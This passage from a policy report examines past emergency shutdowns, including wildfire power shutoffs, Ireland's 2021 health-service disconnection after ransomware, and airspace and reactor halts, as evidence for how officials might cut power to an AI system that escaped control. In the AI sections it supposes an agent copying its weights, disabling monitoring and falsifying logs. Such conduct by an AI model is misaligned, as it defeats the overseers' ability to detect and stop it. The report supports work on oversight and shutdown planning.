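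Going ahead with the shutoff would not have prevented the fire, because PG&E's shutoffs covered only distribution lines, which supply neighbourhoods and individual homes. The fire began on a transmission line, which carries power over long distances and would have stayed on. San Diego's utility was willing to switch off transmission lines in windstorms. According to BTW Media, the prosecutor found no evidence that leaving such lines out of PG&E's programme was criminally negligent, but concluded that the line that started the fire would have qualified for a shutoff if the programme had covered transmission lines.

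The underlying fault was poor maintenance. KQED reports that a worn iron hook on a nearly century-old tower snapped and dropped a live cable against the steel, and that the regulator's investigators blamed years of inadequate inspection. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

### October 2019: cuts on a far larger scale

PG&E cut power to about 729,000 customer accounts in 35 counties from 9 to 12 October 2019. It cut power to 177,000 accounts from 23 to 25 October and 941,000 from 26 October to 1 November, and many customers had no power for nearly a week. The figures come from CPUC's *Presiding Officer’s Decision on Alleged Violations of Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2021), an administrative law judge's review of how PG&E carried out the shutoffs.

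PG&E had told customers to check its website for news, but the site was down or faulty for most of the first shutoff. Its outage maps were wrong, which made it harder for San José to refuel generators and choose where to open help centres. About 50,000 customers received no advance notice. PG&E answered that this was less than 3% of those affected, that the rules required notice only "whenever possible", and that nobody had shown that a missed warning had harmed anyone. The judge rejected all three points. A consumer group had argued that the missed warnings were unreasonable because PG&E knew in September that it lacked contact details for up to 5% of its customers.

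About 1,100 of the customers who got no warning were on the Medical Baseline programme, which serves people with medical needs for electricity. PG&E was supposed to telephone and text them, then visit if they did not respond. The judge found that PG&E had not shown it was impossible to warn them. San José had staff ready to knock on doors but learned whom to visit only 30 minutes before the cut, because PG&E sent the list through the county. Many patients lost power for medical devices and refrigerated medicines, some of them several times in one month. The regulator's consumer advocates reported that two hospitals lost grid power in all three shutoffs.

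Any deaths from the shutoffs would be hard to detect in mortality statistics. If 729,000 accounts represent about two million people, the first shutoff would have caused about eight deaths at the rate estimated for Spain's 2025 blackout, too few to stand out from ordinary variation. The true number could be higher, because many Californians went without power for longer than Spaniards did, or lower, because most had been warned.

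The judge set a penalty of $106 million. He subtracted $86 million for bill credits that PG&E had already given customers at the governor's request, leaving $20 million, most of it for further credits. PG&E admitted that it "fell short of what our customers expect and deserve", CBS News reported. The judge penalised PG&E for carrying out the shutoffs badly, not for deciding to cut the power.

### What the first October shutoff cost

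Wara estimated that the first shutoff would cost customers up to $2.5 billion. He used Berkeley Lab's online calculator of outage costs and left out large businesses because the affected areas were mostly suburban, rural or mountainous, according to News Sniffer's *California power outages could cost region more than $2bn, some experts say*. Households accounted for only $65 million of the total, roughly $100 each, and small businesses accounted for the remaining 97%.

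The estimate is probably too high. About 160,000 small and medium businesses lost power in the autumn shutoffs, so a loss of $2.4 billion from the first shutoff alone implies an average of at least $15,000 per business. By September 2020, 367 commercial customers had filed claims for the October shutoffs. Their median claim was about $2,700, although a few large ones raised the average to nearly $17,000. Firms with big losses were also more likely to file, so the average loss across all businesses was probably lower. Most businesses also had warning, and in Brattle's Texas survey, advance notice cut a small firm's expected loss nearly in half.

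Converting the $2.5 billion figure to a cost per MWh gives a rough check. If the average account would have used 1.5 kilowatts for two days, customers went without about 52,000 MWh, which works out to about $48,000 per MWh. At Brattle's 16-hour average of $13,581 per MWh, the total would be nearer $700 million.

Neither figure includes what public bodies spent. Santa Rosa put its costs for the first shutoff at $485,000, and San José spent more than $1 million on the autumn's shutoffs, plus staff time worth another $1.2 million. The two figures also leave out the cost of adapting. In ABC7 News' *Blackouts may cost state $2.6 billion, I-Team investigates*, Catherine Wolfram, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that having to buy a backup generator is "basically like a tax" on running a business in the state.

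These costs have to be weighed against the fires the shutoffs prevented. According to Knowledge (XXG), which appears to be a copy of a Wikipedia article, PG&E found 662 cases of damage after the October shutoffs, and the modelling firm Technosylva estimated that 560 of them would have started a fire if the lines had been live. Most fires stay small, so this does not mean the shutoffs prevented 560 disasters. At the same cost per account, the three shutoffs would have cost between $1.8 billion and $6.3 billion in total. But PG&E put its liability for the Camp Fire alone at $10.5 billion, so preventing one fire of that size would have justified all three.

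### Why PG&E changed its mind

In eleven months, PG&E's finances had changed much more than its equipment or the weather. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire liabilities, according to CPM, a law firm that represents fire victims. The state confirmed in May that PG&E's line had started the Camp Fire, and a grand jury was already hearing evidence for criminal charges. PG&E's managers would have found it very hard to defend another fatal fire during a windstorm.

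PG&E's customers bore most of the costs of a shutoff. Governor Newsom pressed the company to compensate them, and it reluctantly agreed to pay $100 per household and $250 per business, KCRW reports. The household credit roughly matched Wara's estimate of the average household's loss, but the business credit was a tiny fraction of the estimated average for businesses.

These figures show how liability affects the decision to cut power. The break-even probability is the chance of disaster at which cutting and not cutting have the same expected cost. If a cut would certainly prevent the disaster, it is the cost of the cut divided by the cost of the disaster:

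- Counting PG&E's costs only: $0.106 billion ÷ $10.5 billion ≈ 1%
- Counting customers' losses, at Wara's estimate: $2.5 billion ÷ $10.5 billion ≈ 24%
- Counting customers' losses, at the lower estimate: $0.7 billion ÷ $10.5 billion ≈ 7%

A company that considered only its own finances would therefore cut power at a 1% chance of another Camp Fire, while its customers might reasonably want it to wait until the chance was 7% or more. The 1% figure is too high, because the $106 million covers all three shutoffs and came mostly from avoidable mistakes. Just before the Camp Fire, PG&E's managers had more reason to hesitate, because their first shutoff, in October 2018, had brought complaints and claims from customers.

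PG&E also had a more formal procedure to follow. In 2018 the regulator required utilities to notify customers of shutoffs and report after each one, and in May 2019 it added detailed rules on whom to warn. These rules made a shutoff easier to defend but still let the companies set the thresholds for cutting power. A 2019 state law also gave utilities a financial reason to plan for safety. A utility needs an approved wildfire plan to get a state safety certificate, which makes it easier to show that its wildfire costs were reasonable and may reduce what it has to repay to the state's wildfire fund. PG&E received its certificate in August 2019, a few weeks before the first big shutoff.

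William Alsup, the federal judge who supervised PG&E's probation after a fatal gas explosion, objected that the company had "cheated on maintenance" until its grid was unsafe in high winds. By this argument, customers lost power because PG&E had put off repairs. That is a fair criticism of the company, but in October 2019 the repairs would still have taken years, and high winds were expected that week.

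### Smaller shutoffs, then larger ones

PG&E's shutoffs shrank quickly after 2019, according to Courthouse News. LAist reports that shutoffs by Southern California Edison, which serves much of the area around Los Angeles, have since grown. The totals in the table may count the same customer more than once.

| Year | Utility | Customers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | PG&E | More than 2 million |
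| 2020 | PG&E | 653,000 |
| 2021 | PG&E | 80,400 |
| 2023 | Edison | 34,000 |
| 2024 | Edison | About 137,000 |
| 2025, to 1 August | Edison | Nearly 526,000 |

Yearly differences in weather explain part of the change. The companies also now shut off fewer lines at once and have insulated bare wires so that those lines can stay on in stronger winds. Edison covered 1,000 miles of line in 2020, according to SCVNews. Its shutoffs grew again partly because it redrew its map of high-risk areas, adding 130,000 customers, and partly because two wet years had left more vegetation to burn.

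Narrower shutoffs require better records. PG&E blamed some of its missed warnings in 2019 on a late change of method, made to narrow the shutoffs, and on customers it had temporarily moved to different circuits. In 2021 it still failed to notify nearly 150,000 customers properly. False alarms are a problem too. In 2020 Edison cut off only 20% of the customers it had warned, and the regulator's president, Marybel Batjer, complained that people were changing their plans for nothing.

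The remaining power cuts keep affecting the same people. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *California Utilities Shut Off Power for Fewer People* gives the example of a PG&E circuit with about 200 customers that lost power six times in 2019, five times in 2020 and twice in 2021.

### Lines left on in January 2025

In January 2025 Edison cut power to 363,196 customers, the largest shutoff in its history. On 7 January, during the shutoff, a fire began beneath Edison's transmission towers in Eaton Canyon, near the suburb of Altadena. The fire killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses.

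Edison had switched off distribution lines just west of the canyon well before the fire began, but it left the transmission lines on. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), a company executive said that Edison usually considers switching off transmission lines only in winds of 60 to 80 mph, and that its readings were lower. A station at the southern end of the canyon recorded a gust of 59 mph about ten minutes before the first report of fire.

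After an 18-month investigation, Los Angeles County (2026) concluded that electricity had arced on a tower on a line that Edison no longer used. An idle line can pick up voltage from live lines nearby, and four live transmission lines ran through the canyon. If the idle line was energized this way, switching off those four would probably have prevented the Eaton fire. Idle lines were already a known danger, since investigators had traced the Kincade fire of October 2019 to an unused PG&E line, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Prosecutors Probe Edison for Criminal Liability in Deadly Fire* (2026). Regulators ordered Edison to assess its 355 miles of idle line in high-risk areas only after the Eaton fire.

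Switching off a transmission line can also be dangerous, because the power it carried shifts to other lines. According to a second Los Angeles Times (2025) report, Edison was warned in 2022 that an emergency shutdown could overload its remaining lines and make a wildfire more likely. Edison repeatedly delayed work that some experts thought would have reduced this risk.

Many residents called Edison that evening and begged it to turn the power off, whereas customers in 2018 had complained when PG&E cut theirs. Edison never switched off eight of the 12 distribution circuits that supply Altadena, even as the fire spread, according to OPB's *5 takeaways from NPR's investigation into the role of distribution lines* (2025). Edison says it handled the shutoffs appropriately. It now faces more than 32,000 plaintiffs, according to Insurance Journal's *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire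 in Los Angeles* (2026).

Not every utility cuts power in advance, even under the threat of huge lawsuits. Los Angeles's city-owned utility, which has about 1.5 million customers, does not carry out preventive shutoffs, according to the California State Assembly.

### How an AI emergency would differ

Power lines had started fires in California for decades, and nobody disputed that they could start more. Yet PG&E began cutting power on a large scale only after its fires had killed more than 100 people in three years. An AI system that had escaped control would be a much less familiar danger, and officials could not point to past disasters to justify a cut. If they behaved as PG&E did, they would order their first big precautionary cut only after a catastrophe.

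A power company can also check wind forecasts against weather stations within hours, and inspectors can count broken branches afterwards. Some similar checks would be possible for AI. Investigators could look for attempts to copy a model's weights or disable monitoring, and the AI Kill Switch Act lists conduct of this kind as grounds for an order. But an agent might falsify the logs, and nobody knows how often such attempts lead to serious harm, so it is hard to set a threshold for a shutdown.

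The third advantage, that power came back within days, would hold only for a narrow cut. Wind dies down by itself, and forecasters can predict roughly when, but a dangerous AI system would remain a threat until engineers had found and secured its copies. If it ran in one building, they might isolate the suspect machines and restore power to the other tenants within days. Officials who had blacked out a region would face growing pressure to restore power before anyone knew whether the search was complete. They would also have had much less time to warn people than PG&E, which had days and still failed to warn 50,000 customers.

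Liability would probably discourage a utility from cutting power to stop an AI system. PG&E feared being sued for fires its lines might start, but a utility supplying a data centre would be unlikely to owe anything for what an AI system did there. If it cut the power and the alarm proved false, it could expect claims from the data centre and its customers. It would therefore have good reason to wait for a binding order, and to ask for legal protection before carrying it out.

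## Ireland 2021: switching off a national health service's computers

On 14 May 2021 Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), switched off all its computer systems to contain ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. The HSE ran the national network itself, so it could cut the connections without waiting for an outside order. The electricity stayed on, so this is a good test of what hospitals lose when only their computers and network links stop.

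The fullest account is *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) by PwC, the accountancy firm that the HSE hired to investigate. The health service had more than 70,000 devices at about 4,000 sites, including 54 acute hospitals. Most relied on one national network with few internal barriers, which made it easy for staff to reach the applications they needed but also for an intruder to move around.

### Six weeks of alerts, then a decision in hours

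The attack began on 18 March, when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. The intruder did little in April, then began breaking into servers and hospitals on 7 May. Security software detected the intrusion several times. PwC does not name the hospitals, but Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General identifies Beaumont as one of them in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022).

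| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software detects two common hacking tools on the first infected computer | None; the software is set to monitor, so it doesn't block them |
| 10 May | A hospital finds one of the same tools on two systems | Its security supplier calls the risk low, and the hospital does not investigate |
| 12 May | The HSE's security supplier flags two servers | The HSE scans them |
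| 12–13 May | Beaumont Hospital in Dublin asks the HSE about suspicious activity from two addresses | The HSE finds that both are its own servers, but wrongly concludes that the activity started at Beaumont |
| 13 May | The supplier reports unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | The HSE's security team asks for the servers to be restarted |

At about 1 a.m. on Friday 14 May the attackers started encrypting files. Hospitals began reporting failures at 2:50. At 4:36 HSE staff found encrypted servers in their own data centre, and five minutes later they declared a critical incident. On a call at 5:10, network and infrastructure specialists decided to cut every internal and external connection. The chief executive told the board at about 6:00, and by 10:00 the HSE had reported that it was switching off all its systems.

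The HSE decided to disconnect 44 days after the first detection but only 2 hours and 20 minutes after the first report of damage. This was partly because it had only about 15 people in cybersecurity roles, whom PwC judged too inexperienced for the work, and nobody senior in charge of cybersecurity. Each alert arrived separately and seemed to need only a routine response. Beaumont and the Department of Health, which had better monitoring, hired specialists as soon as they saw similar signs. Beaumont reset 4,500 passwords and the department installed new security software, and both escaped widespread encryption.

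The HSE could have taken the same simple steps before 14 May without shutting anything down. Switching off the computers of a working national health service on the evidence of 13 May would have been much harder to justify, and nobody seems to have considered it. By 5:10 the next morning the choice was easier, because the attack had already disabled many of the systems a shutdown would affect. HSE managers later estimated that the ransomware had encrypted 80% of their systems. The speed of the order is therefore weak evidence that officials would shut down healthy systems quickly. If an AI system got out of control without visibly breaking anything, officials would be in the same position as the HSE on 13 May.

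The shutdown also came four hours after the encryption began, too late to save most of the files. But it removed the intruder's access and may have protected systems the ransomware had not reached.

### What stopped while the power stayed on

Hospital staff lost their shared records, laboratory systems and scans at once. They also lost the email and networked telephones they needed to organise a response, so they used mobiles, analogue lines, fax machines and meetings instead. The HSE texted staff's work phones about the attack at around 2 p.m., nearly nine hours after the decision. The table draws on PwC and the Comptroller and Auditor General.

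| What failed | How it affected patients |
|---|---|
| Patient records | Staff could not see medical histories and struggled to match patients with their paper files |
| Laboratory systems | Staff carried handwritten forms to the laboratory and results back, which was slower and more prone to error |
| Imaging network | Hospitals could still take X-rays but could not share them or see older ones |
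| Radiotherapy | Five centres stopped treatment; without the stored plans, staff could not safely continue a course |
| Prescribing | Doctors had less information about patients' medicines |
| Appointments | One hospital could not process patients unless they brought their appointment letter |

A radiotherapy machine can have electricity and still be unusable without the network, because it must deliver a precise dose to the right place and a networked computer holds the plan. Some cancer patients needed new scans at private hospitals before treatment could resume.

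On the first morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals announced cancellations, but emergency care continued. Appointments fell by 80% in some areas, according to ITPro's *The HSE cyber attack was a "landmark event" in Ireland*. Mistakes also became more likely. In one case, a surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, although the patient had already had the operation.

Some services were barely affected. The National Ambulance Service kept working normally, and the online COVID-19 vaccination system, which ran in the cloud, was off for only a few hours. PwC thought the services that still relied on paper were arguably best able to cope. That implies a similar cut would do more harm in a health service that has digitised further, and probably in Ireland now than in 2021.

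Some of this harm came from the order to disconnect, and some would have happened anyway because of the ransomware. At hospitals with only moderate problems, local systems generally still worked, and the main difficulty was that the HSE had cut off the national ones. The disruption at these hospitals is the clearest example of harm caused by the shutdown itself, but nobody measured it separately.

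### Four months to reconnect

The HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, and its continuity plans did not cover weeks without any computers. It also had to make sure no trace of the intruder remained. Hospitals where the intruder had been active reconnected in stages, first without the internet, then with limited internet access, and finally as normal.

On 20 May the attackers posted a link to a decryption tool, although the HSE had refused to pay the ransom of nearly $20 million. The HSE's contractor, Mandiant, tested the tool and built a more reliable version. Even so, the HSE had decrypted only 47% of its servers a month after the attack. It had decrypted 94% after two months and all of them after three. By 21 September, 130 days after the attack, 1,075 of 1,087 applications were working again.

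Without the key, the HSE would have had to restore much of its data from tapes and disks, which would have taken far longer. PwC thought the HSE would probably have lost a lot of data too. Officials reconnecting a network after an AI emergency might similarly have to search it for hidden copies of the AI, and they could not count on the attacker's help.

### What Ireland paid, and what it didn't count

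The HSE (2024) put the total cost at €102,099,792, including legal costs, in a letter to a member of parliament. But in a later letter, the HSE (2025) described the same sum as money "invested in cybersecurity related initiatives", so at least part of it paid for better security rather than damage.

The Comptroller and Auditor General broke down the roughly €51 million spent in 2021: €17 million for outside specialists and other professional services, €14 million for extra costs at HSE hospitals, €13 million for hardware, and €7 million for software and other items. The figures leave out the independently run voluntary hospitals, as well as the staff time spent repairing systems, keeping paper records and typing them up later. They also don't include a value for cancelled care.

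That omission could easily matter more than everything in the official total. The HSE had a budget of nearly €22 billion in 2021, so €102 million was less than two days' spending. If, for illustration, the health service had provided a tenth less care for one month, the lost care would normally have cost about €180 million to provide.

Acting early was much cheaper. Beaumont put its additional costs at €512,000, and the Department of Health spent almost €650,000 on its immediate response. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because both are far smaller than the HSE and Beaumont still lost access to national systems. The HSE has estimated that the security improvements PwC recommended would cost almost €657 million over seven years.

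So far, compensation has been more for stolen data than for delayed treatment. The HSE wrote to 90,936 people whose information the attackers had taken. RTÉ (2025) reported that by November 2025 about 620 legal proceedings were under way and the HSE was expected to offer each claimant €750 plus €650 for legal costs. One law firm representing more than 100 people received such an offer that December (The Irish Times, *HSE offers €750 to victims of system-wide cyberattack*, 2025).

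Nobody knows how many patients the shutdown harmed. PwC found a lack of data, partly because of the backlog of paper records and partly because COVID-19 was also disrupting hospitals. By May 2024, the State Claims Agency was handling only 12 personal-injury claims linked to the attack, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *HSE facing 473 lawsuits after Russian cyber attack* (2024). The number of claims is a poor guide to the number of patients harmed, since a patient whose cancer grew during a delay would find it very hard to prove the cause.

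### Ransomware and deaths in American hospitals

The best estimate of deaths comes from the United States, where ransomware has hit enough hospitals for a statistical comparison. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021 in an earlier draft.

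It was not obvious that deaths would increase. Some American research suggests that hospitals often overtreat patients. In one study, heart patients were no more likely to die during national cardiology conferences, when senior doctors were away and patients received less intensive treatment. But research on nurses' strikes had found a large increase in deaths.

The researchers studied patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because the hospital could not have turned them away. These patients are sicker than average, since people with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day. Before adjusting for health, they were about 2.8 percentage points more likely to die than patients who had gone home in the preceding weeks, even at hospitals with no attack. The researchers therefore compared this gap at attacked hospitals with the gap at other hospitals, as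 in the study of Texas nursing homes.

The other hospitals were in the same state but a different hospital market, so they were unlikely to receive patients diverted from the attacked one. After adjusting for age, illness and type of admission, Neprash and colleagues found that an attack raised the in-hospital death rate by 1.27 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 2.1). The average rate was 3.74%, so this is a rise of about a third, or one additional death for every 79 patients present. A comparison with hospitals that were attacked later gave a similar result of 1.40 points.

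The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers left out two large attacks, the estimate fell only to 1.15 points, but it was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The earlier draft's main estimate was 0.77 points, which was also not significant at that level. That draft also found no increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some patients may have died only slightly sooner, or died in hospital because staff could not arrange for them to go home. The 30-day measure might also be too imprecise to detect a real effect.

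SecureWorld (2024) reports an earlier estimate that put the death toll at 42 to 67 Medicare patients over six years. Including younger patients would raise the total. But Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in hospital is "still a really unlikely event".

Assuming a round number of 10,000 people in Irish hospitals on 14 May, the American estimate would imply 127 deaths, with a range of roughly 40 to 210. Ireland normally has about 2,700 deaths a month, so that increase would be hard to see in national statistics. At the American value of $13.7 million per life, these deaths would add about $1.7 billion, more than ten times the official cost of the attack. The death estimate may be too high because Irish inpatients include many younger people, who are less likely to die.

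It could also be too low, because American patients could go to other hospitals. Attacked hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the study's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). McGlave and colleagues found that the number of emergency patients arriving by ambulance fell by 26% and revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44%. Nearby hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, and the researchers detected no increase in deaths there. When Ireland disconnected its whole public system, only private hospitals could take in displaced patients, and they had far less capacity.

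### CrowdStrike and Change Healthcare

A supplier's mistake can also disable hospitals' computers. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Researchers tested remotely whether hospitals' internet-facing services were responding, and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, about a third. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that 239 of the 1,098 disrupted services dealt directly with patients, 169 supported hospital operations and 58 supported research.

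CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked whether the affected networks used its software, and that a separate Microsoft cloud failure happened at about the same time. The study therefore can't attribute every disruption to CrowdStrike, but it still shows how many hospitals can lose services at once, which matters more for judging an off-switch. A scan from outside cannot detect most internal systems, and the study did not measure harm to patients.

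A cut can affect patients whose own hospital still has working computers, as happened with the American company Change Healthcare. Change, which is owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, passes prescriptions and insurance claims between pharmacies, doctors, hospitals and insurers across the country. Intruders entered its systems on 12 February 2024 and launched ransomware on 21 February. UnitedHealth disconnected Change from its customers that day to stop the attack spreading.

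Pharmacies could no longer check many patients' insurance, so some patients had to pay full price or go without medicines. Hospitals and doctors could not send bills. UnitedHealth restored electronic prescribing in early March and began restoring medical claims later that month. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment, and 94% reported financial harm. UnitedHealth put its own costs for 2024 at about $3.1 billion and lent providers about $9 billion to keep them operating.

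UnitedHealth's costs alone were roughly 25 times the HSE's official total, although UnitedHealth had disconnected only one subsidiary and the HSE had disconnected an entire health service. The two totals cover different costs, and the United States has far more people, but disconnecting one widely connected company can clearly have national effects.

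## Airspace and reactors: national systems halted as a precaution

The Irish health service disconnected its computers when an attacker was already damaging them. Governments have also halted working national systems because they feared what would happen if the systems kept running. The United States emptied its airspace on 11 September 2001, much of Europe closed its airspace because of volcanic ash in April 2010, and Japan's nuclear reactors all went offline after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. Clearing US airspace took two and a half hours from the order to land, while Japan's last reactor stopped 14 months after the disaster.

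### American airspace, 11 September 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped flights across larger and larger areas. The table combines the FAA's timeline with *Staff Statement 17* from the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks.

| Time | What happened | What controllers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 8:46 | First plane hits the World Trade Center | |
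| 9:03–9:04 | Second plane hits | Departures from New England and eastern New York State |
| 9:06 | | Departures across the Northeast bound for or through New York's airspace |
| 9:08 | | Departures anywhere in the country bound for or through New York's airspace |
| 9:25 | A third plane is missing | All civilian departures nationwide |
| 9:37 | Third plane hits the Pentagon | |
| 9:42–9:45 | Controllers learn of the Pentagon crash from television | All flights; aircraft must land at the nearest airport |
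| About 12:15 | | The sky is clear of commercial and private aircraft |

At 9:25 officials knew that two planes had hit the towers, that a third had vanished, and that a hijacker had said "we have some planes". They did not know how many planes had been hijacked, and some of what they believed was wrong. One report placed American 11 on its way to Washington after it had already hit the north tower, and controllers suspected a Delta flight that had not been hijacked.

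Ben Sliney gave the order to land on his first day as national operations manager at the FAA's Command Center in Virginia. The centre had ordered the nationwide stop on departures while executives at headquarters were still discussing it. In testimony to the 9/11 Commission (2004), Sliney said he believed he had the authority to give both orders, and Monte Belger, then the FAA's acting deputy head, agreed. AIN (2007), an aviation trade publication, reports that the FAA's head, Jane Garvey, ordered the stop on departures at 9:26. The Commission's version is better supported because it draws on recordings and sworn testimony.

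Nobody had practised for the national shutdown. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001) describes Cold War plans for grounding all civilian aircraft in a defence emergency, though their last publicly known field test was in 1962. But controllers stopped departures at particular airports almost every day, and Sliney told the Commission that a national stop differed only in scope.

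The FAA was much slower that morning to decide whether to ask the military for help, a decision its staff did not make every day. Headquarters knew by 9:34 that hijackers had taken a fourth plane, United 93. At 9:49 the Command Center suggested that somebody should decide whether to request fighter jets, and a headquarters official replied that everybody had just left the room. By the time the plane crashed at 10:03, nobody at headquarters had asked the military for help.

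The FAA had also done little about vaguer warnings that summer, when American intelligence agencies were expecting an attack. It sent airlines information circulars full of caveats but never directed them to tighten security. Belger testified that the FAA would have acted on information about a threat to aviation, which one commissioner, Jamie Gorelick, called "almost tautological". Another, John Lehman, said that the warnings had reached the FAA's security chief and that an assistant to Garvey had filtered them out. Whichever account is right, the general warnings did not lead the FAA to order even extra searches of hand luggage, which would have cost far less than closing the airspace.

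About 4,500 aircraft landed, roughly one every two seconds, without an accident. Many flights from abroad lacked the fuel to turn back, so they landed in Canada. AIN counts 120 of them, while Transport Geography's *Closure of the North American Airspace, September 11, 2001* gives about 235. As far as anyone knows, the order to land prevented no attack, since all four hijacked planes had crashed by 10:03, but Sliney testified that nobody had criticised him directly and that the decisions neither helped nor hurt his career.

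Airspace reopened at 11 a.m. on 13 September, two days after it closed. The FAA's air traffic director wrote that his staff restarted the system "a little at a time" (quoted in Dwyre, 2021, *Shutting Down the Sky*). Only 250 commercial aircraft were flying by 4:30 that afternoon, according to AIN (2007). Charter flights got full clearance the next day, while private flying remained restricted.

The halt cost American passenger airlines $988 million between 11 and 14 September, according to GAO's *Financial Management* (2001), a review by Congress's auditors. The airlines' trade association put the loss at $1.32 billion, including cargo carriers' losses. It had first claimed $1.4 billion, by multiplying the industry's daily operating costs by four. *Assessing Losses for the Airline Industry and Its Workers* (2001), by the Democratic staff of the Joint Economic Committee, pointed out that grounded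 planes burn no fuel, that airlines did not have to pay all their staff, and that many of the cancelled flights would have lost money anyway. It estimated the loss at $815 million to $1.1 billion.

These figures leave out what the halt cost travellers and businesses waiting for freight. GAO expected airlines to lose $6.5 billion to $10.5 billion by the end of the year, so the four days accounted for only 9% to 15% of the total. Most of the rest came from people being afraid to fly. Congress gave the airlines $5 billion and offered another $10 billion in loan guarantees, in a law the president signed 11 days after the attacks. The law included no aid for the nearly 100,000 workers whom airlines were laying off.

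### European airspace, April 2010

Volcanic ash can melt inside a jet engine and choke it. A British Airways jumbo jet near Java in 1982 and a KLM one over Alaska in 1989 each lost all four engines in ash, although both crews restarted them and landed. International guidance therefore told pilots to avoid ash entirely, a rule summarised as "No flights in volcanic ash" in slides from the DLR Institute of Atmospheric Physics, part of Germany's aerospace centre. Engine makers had not agreed on a safe concentration.

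When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began emitting ash on 14 April 2010, forecasters in Britain predicted where the ash would drift, and national authorities closed the airspace in its predicted path. Under this rule, officials did not have to weigh the danger against the cost. Centre for Aviation's *EUROCONTROL* (2010) reports that daily flights were down 27% on Thursday, 59% on Friday and 78% on Saturday compared with a week earlier. FlightGlobal reports that more than 20 countries eventually declared airspace unavailable, closing about 300 airports.

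The closures disrupted more than 100,000 flights and 10 million passenger journeys over eight days, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic body. At the worst point, just under 30% of the world's scheduled passenger capacity was grounded (IATA's *The Impact of Eyjafjallajokull's Volcanic Ash Plume* (2010)).

| Estimate | What it measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| IATA, the airlines' trade body | Airline revenue lost worldwide | More than $1.7 billion |
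| Oxford Economics, for Airbus | World output lost in the first week | $4.7 billion |
| DLR Institute of Atmospheric Physics | Economic loss | About €4 billion (some $5.4 billion) |

AVweb's *Icelandic Volcano's Ash Cloud Impact, By The Numbers* reports the revenue figure, which overstates what airlines lost because they saved on fuel. *The Economic Impact of Air Travel Restrictions* gives the output figure, which works out at about $470 per disrupted journey. The study's sponsor sells aircraft to the airlines that were demanding an end to the closure, but the German estimate is similar.

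European airlines got no rescue fund like the American one, and EU law still required them to feed and house stranded passengers. Air traffic control providers, which charge for each flight but have mostly fixed costs, lost up to €25 million a day, according to Centre for Aviation's *CANSO announces 3.5% drop in global air traffic* (2010).

Airlines criticised the rule within days. KLM, Lufthansa and British Airways flew aircraft without passengers through the closed airspace, reported no damage and pressed governments to reopen it. On 19 April the EU's transport ministers agreed to divide the sky into zones according to how much ash each contained. The next day, once engine makers had accepted a limit, Britain's aviation regulator allowed flights in air with up to 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre. In May it permitted up to 4 milligrams for short periods.

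Critics called the closure overcautious and argued that earlier tests could have reopened the airspace sooner. They were probably right, since engine makers could have agreed on an ash limit at any time in the previous two decades. But the test flights were weaker evidence than the airlines suggested, because an engine undamaged by one trip through thin ash could still be damaged by thicker ash or repeated trips.

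The rule let officials close the airspace quickly, but gave them no way to reopen it until the ash had gone. A rule requiring officials to shut down a data centre at any sign of an escaped AI system would have the same weakness. Unless they had agreed beforehand what evidence would justify switching it back on, they would have to decide under pressure from the businesses losing money.

### Japan's reactors after March 2011

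Japan had 54 nuclear reactors when an earthquake struck in March 2011. The 11 operating reactors nearest the earthquake shut down automatically, including three at Fukushima Daiichi. Those three melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling.

The remaining reactors shut down gradually, without an order to stop at once. In May 2011 the prime minister, Naoto Kan, asked Chubu Electric to close its Hamaoka station, in an area where seismologists expected a major earthquake. He had no legal power to order the closure, but the company complied within days. Elsewhere, reactors ran until their next routine inspection, due about every 13 months, and then stayed off because the government wanted new safety tests before any restart and provincial governors withheld their consent. The last reactor stopped on 5 May 2012. Two ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, and then none did until August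 2015. By the end of 2024 only 14 had restarted.

The slow halt gave power companies time to bring old oil and gas stations back into service and buy fuel for them. Apart from rolling blackouts around Tokyo in the first weeks, the power mostly stayed on. Japan's economy ministry estimated the extra fuel cost at about ¥3.6 trillion (roughly $36 billion) for the 2013 financial year. Customers paid much of it through higher electricity bills.

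Higher bills may also have killed people. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, concluded that they caused more deaths than the accident did. Some regions had relied on nuclear power more than others, so their prices rose by different amounts. The economists could therefore test whether people used less electricity where it had become dearer, and whether very cold weather then killed more of them. In simplified form:

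extra deaths = (increase in the death rate on a very cold day for each 1% rise in price) × (price rise in %) × (number of very cold days) × (population)

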